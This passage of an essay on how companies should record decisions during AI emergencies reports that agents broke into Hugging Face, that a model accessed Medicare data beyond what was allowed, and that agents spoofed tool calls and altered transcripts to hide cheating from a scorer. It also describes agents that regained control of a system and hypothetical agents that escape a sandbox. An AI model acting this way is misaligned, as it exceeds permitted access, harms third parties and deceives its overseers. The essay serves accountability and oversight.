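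OpenAI may have fuller records that it hasn't published. It described its report as technical and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Its plan for future incidents includes clarifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return. That should help, but the plan doesn't require those people to write down their reasons.

Much of what OpenAI did disclose counts against it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI also admitted that it did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that the company discovered the connection when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already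 had been.

### The Medicare intrusion

The review that followed the Hugging Face incident uncovered another. On June 18 an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gave these dates in its report of a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6:

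| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The model accesses the statistics | Apparently nobody |
| August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing training incidents | Some people at OpenAI |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a publicly available address | The Australian government could have known |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breaches | The public |
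| October 6 | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologizes at the hearing | |

The government received its warning 84 days after the intrusion, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out. During the first part of the delay, OpenAI had not detected the access. During the second, people knew about it, so somebody presumably decided to wait or neglected to act. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests the company had wanted to know more before it wrote to anyone. The account of the hearing doesn't show who made that choice or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for an earlier warning.

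The email to a public address also shows why a log should record when a message was received as well as when it was sent. A company can truthfully enter "government informed" when no official with authority has read the message.

Some of the Australian government's emails and texts have become public, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that they showed delays and worries in Canberra. For OpenAI's side, the public has an account from an executive, who gave it after the event and had a reason to present the delay as a lesson learned. He may be right, but a dated note from August would be better evidence.

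A machine's logs made it possible to discover an event that apparently no person had noticed. Minutes can't do that, because they record only what somebody in the room knows. But the logs could not show whom OpenAI should warn or when, and OpenAI's decision about that is what angered the Australians.

### What AI rules require companies to keep

Europe has the most detailed reporting rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

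The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Under it, companies should submit an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They should describe the chain of events, the cause and their response, and keep the documentation for at least five years. An investigator could learn a good deal from these records, but a company can describe its response fully without saying who argued against it.

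California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Act can cover models used only inside the company. But its definition of a critical incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it. The report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. California also exempts these reports from its public-records law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

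These deadlines push companies to record facts quickly. If they had applied to the Medicare case, they would have made a delay like that one harder to defend. They don't require minutes of the discussion behind a decision.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, is a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that will "oversee and receive reports" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). None of the four commitments mentions recording decisions. The committee could still ask for a log of decisions as part of those reports, an easy improvement because it needs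 no new law.

Published proposals have focused on AI systems and on access for investigators. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked the agents to do, according to The Next Web. Publishing those requests would reveal one kind of human decision. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents.

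METR has called for independent investigations that trace an agent's misbehavior to its training and judge whether the planned remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for investigators with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, and thought a law might be needed for the more severe incidents. No published proposal seems to cover how a company's leaders should record their own deliberations in an AI emergency.

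### What changes when some of the advisers are machines

A group handling an AI emergency may also ask an AI system for advice. Suppose a company's duty manager asks an AI assistant whether an alarm is real, and the assistant puts the chance at 70 percent. A security engineer says aloud that she thinks it is closer to 20 percent. If the manager sides with her and nobody logs her estimate, an inquiry a month later can read the assistant's answer word for word but will find no record of hers. The manager will appear to have ignored the only advice he received.

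If the engineer privately asks the assistant whether she is being foolish to worry, the system may store her question verbatim without her expecting it. Her private doubt would then have less protection than a remark in a minuted meeting. An emergency body should decide beforehand whether members' private questions to AI systems are part of its record. I think a sensible rule would keep them in the reviewer's file and out of the minutes, unless the member used the answer to advise the group.

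Machine records can also be unreliable, even when they are long. METR estimated that more than 7 percent of the transcripts it studied contained spoofed tool calls, in which an agent ran a different command from the one shown in its transcript. All the cases it found were small experiments. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

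The agents altered transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them and disqualify any agent that had found its answer improperly. METR understood that the scorer did no such check. Expecting a reader was enough to change the agents' behavior, as the argument about human advisers predicts. But the agents were trying to hide cheating, so they were avoiding accountability rather than withholding candid advice.

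Agents can also read records that people leave within their reach. Agents in the earlier incident had left key material and code in an unprotected part of Artifactory. On July 19, agents in a separate test recovered both and used them to regain control of Artifactory. A group discussing how to contain an agent should therefore keep its log on paper or on a system the agent can't reach.

Using AI to write the record introduces errors. METR relied on AI agents to analyze its transcripts because some ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Taking minutes of a meeting is a much easier task for AI, but a single dropped "not" can reverse someone's advice. Someone who was in the room should correct the minutes the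 same day.

Finally, lessons about AI may go out of date before a sealed archive opens. If a lesson lost half its value each year, it would retain about 84 percent if published after three months, but only 0.4 percent after eight years. That rate is invented and probably fits a software weakness better than a human failing. Officials could still learn in 2034 from how a warning failed to reach OpenAI's leaders. But OpenAI's next test started long before that, so other developers need the basic lesson within months.

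### A record in four layers

No single record can meet all these needs, but a group can release different parts of its records at different times. The people handling the emergency would get a decision log first. Within days, a reviewer with security clearance, chosen by somebody outside the group, would get the log, the AI systems' transcripts and the draft minutes. The group would publish lessons without names within six months, and the minutes with names after eight years.

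| Layer | Who reads it, and when | Precedent | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The response team, at once | British emergency services | Keeping it from AI agents during an incident |
| Cleared reviewer | The reviewer, within days | The NTSB, and METR's work at OpenAI | Full access to the human decisions at an AI company |
| Lessons without names | Everyone, within six months | The reports on the Hugging Face incident | Whether members of a small group remain anonymous and frank |
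| Attributed minutes | Everyone, after eight years | The Bank of England's transcripts of its rate-setting meetings | A seal on a private company's minutes that survives a lawsuit |

Each of the four layers has a precedent, but nobody seems to have tried them all together in an AI emergency. The reviewer might discourage frank advice more than the eight-year seal encourages it.

OpenAI's technical report is close to the third layer on its own. The company published it 37 days after linking its agents to the attack, and it taught other developers a lot without naming any employee. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complained that the report contained essentially no reasoning from the models or the staff. Without a log and a reviewer to back them up, unattributed lessons can protect the organization as much as the individuals.

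The group could also record its meetings so the reviewer can check the minutes, then erase the audio after the review. This would limit what a leak could reveal, but historians could not later use the recordings to correct the minutes.

### Testing the layers on a sound decision

Suppose an alarm sounds at an AI company at 2:10 a.m., and five people join a call. The security engineer puts the chance that some agents have reached the internet at one in five. Stopping the test will waste a week's work, but letting escaped agents continue would do about twenty times as much harm, so the group stops the test. In the morning they learn that the agents never left the sandbox.

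The head of research is furious about the lost week. The engineer can defend herself because the log already contains the one-in-five estimate and her reason for stopping. The reviewer reads the file that week and finds nothing wrong. The published lesson might be that this kind of alarm is usually false but still worth acting on. It doesn't need to name the engineer, and few people will be interested in the minutes in eight years' time.

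Security staff would still object that the log could help attackers, because it describes which weakness triggered the alarm and how the company contained the agents. The secretary can put these details in a separate technical annex, which the log cites only by number. The company can release the annex after the software's developer has fixed the weakness. OpenAI similarly reported one flaw in Artifactory to the developer on July 6 and described it publicly on August 26.

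But some information, such as a workable method for making a dangerous biological virus, poses a risk that no software update can remove. An annex containing it may have to stay closed when the minutes open. Somebody outside the company should approve each extension of the closure, because otherwise staff could keep embarrassing material closed by calling it dangerous.

### Testing the layers on an honest mistake

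Now suppose a researcher on the call says the strange network traffic is only agents downloading software packages. The others believe him and let the test continue. Agents then break into the network of a firm that supplies hospitals.

The reviewer finds from the transcripts that the agents had been online since 1:40 a.m. The researcher was wrong, but the log, written at 2:31, contains his explanation and shows that he was looking at a screen that listed package downloads. The reviewer also learns that another team saw the same behavior a month earlier and told nobody on the call. The company can publish that lesson long before anyone reads the researcher's name.

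The company's lawyers have good reason to object to these records. The hospital supplier will sue, and it can ask a court for the log and the minutes. The engineer's honest estimate of "one in five" would help the supplier show that the company knew about the danger and carried on. The eight-year seal is only a promise by the company, and a court need not respect it. The lawyers may therefore tell staff to discuss serious risks by telephone.

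Their advice would be worse for the company than it looks, because the agents' transcripts exist anyway. A jury could see that the agents got out at 1:40 and that the company let them run after 2:30, but it would have no evidence from the time of why anyone thought this was reasonable. Witnesses would have to supply the reasons months later, when they have an obvious motive to make them sound better. A company therefore has more need to record its staff's reasoning when it keeps more complete records of its agents.

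This reply works best when the decision was reasonable. If the lawyers expect a written record to make their client's decisions look careless, they will still prefer not to have one. The company's interests may also differ from those of the researcher, who needs the log as evidence that he didn't invent the explanation.

A law like the one that protects cockpit recordings could make the bargain safer by barring the attributed minutes from civil suits for eight years while leaving the log and the agents' transcripts available. The supplier could then prove what happened and what the company decided, but could not question the engineer about every half-formed idea. Some victims would lose useful evidence, which would be hard to justify if people had died.

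### Testing the layers on a cover-up

Finally, suppose the group discovers on the third day that the agents are inside the supplier's network. The chair wants to say nothing until after a product launch and tells the log-keeper to write "no outside systems affected".

The reviewer can compare that entry with the agents' transcripts, which show the outside system's address. This is like comparing the chair's log with the control room's log on the power shutdown call, except that a machine now keeps one of the records and has no career to protect. If the company sends fingerprints of both records to a court as it makes them, the chair can't secretly replace either one.

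A cleverer chair could avoid false entries by telephoning two colleagues, agreeing to wait and writing nothing. The layers can't recover that conversation. But the rules can list decisions that always need an entry, including whether to warn the people affected, and require one even when the decision is to wait. A missing entry for day three would then be a breach that the reviewer could see without knowing what anyone said. In the Medicare case, such a rule would have required someone at OpenAI to write down in August why Australia did not yet need to know.

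The reviewer must also be free to report what she finds. METR deserves credit for describing the considerable constraints it worked under. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and limited it to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions and wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to them. But it acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction.

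Critics of secrecy have a strong case against letting the company choose its reviewer. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", according to Mother Jones. A court or regulator should appoint the reviewer, and the company should be able to edit her conclusions only to remove dangerous technical details. She should also be able to send evidence of a crime to prosecutors.

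Sealing the records should not delay a warning to the victims. The supplier needs to know on the third day that agents are in its network, and it can protect itself without learning who on the call wanted to keep quiet.

The reviewer could also open the minutes early when she finds a cover-up, so that the chair can't hide the break-in for eight years. But the engineer can't know what a future reviewer will regard as a cover-up, so she may speak less frankly to be safe. The grounds for opening the minutes early should therefore be few and specific, such as a deliberately false entry, a destroyed record or a missed legal deadline for warning someone. A bad estimate should not be one of them, however much harm it caused.
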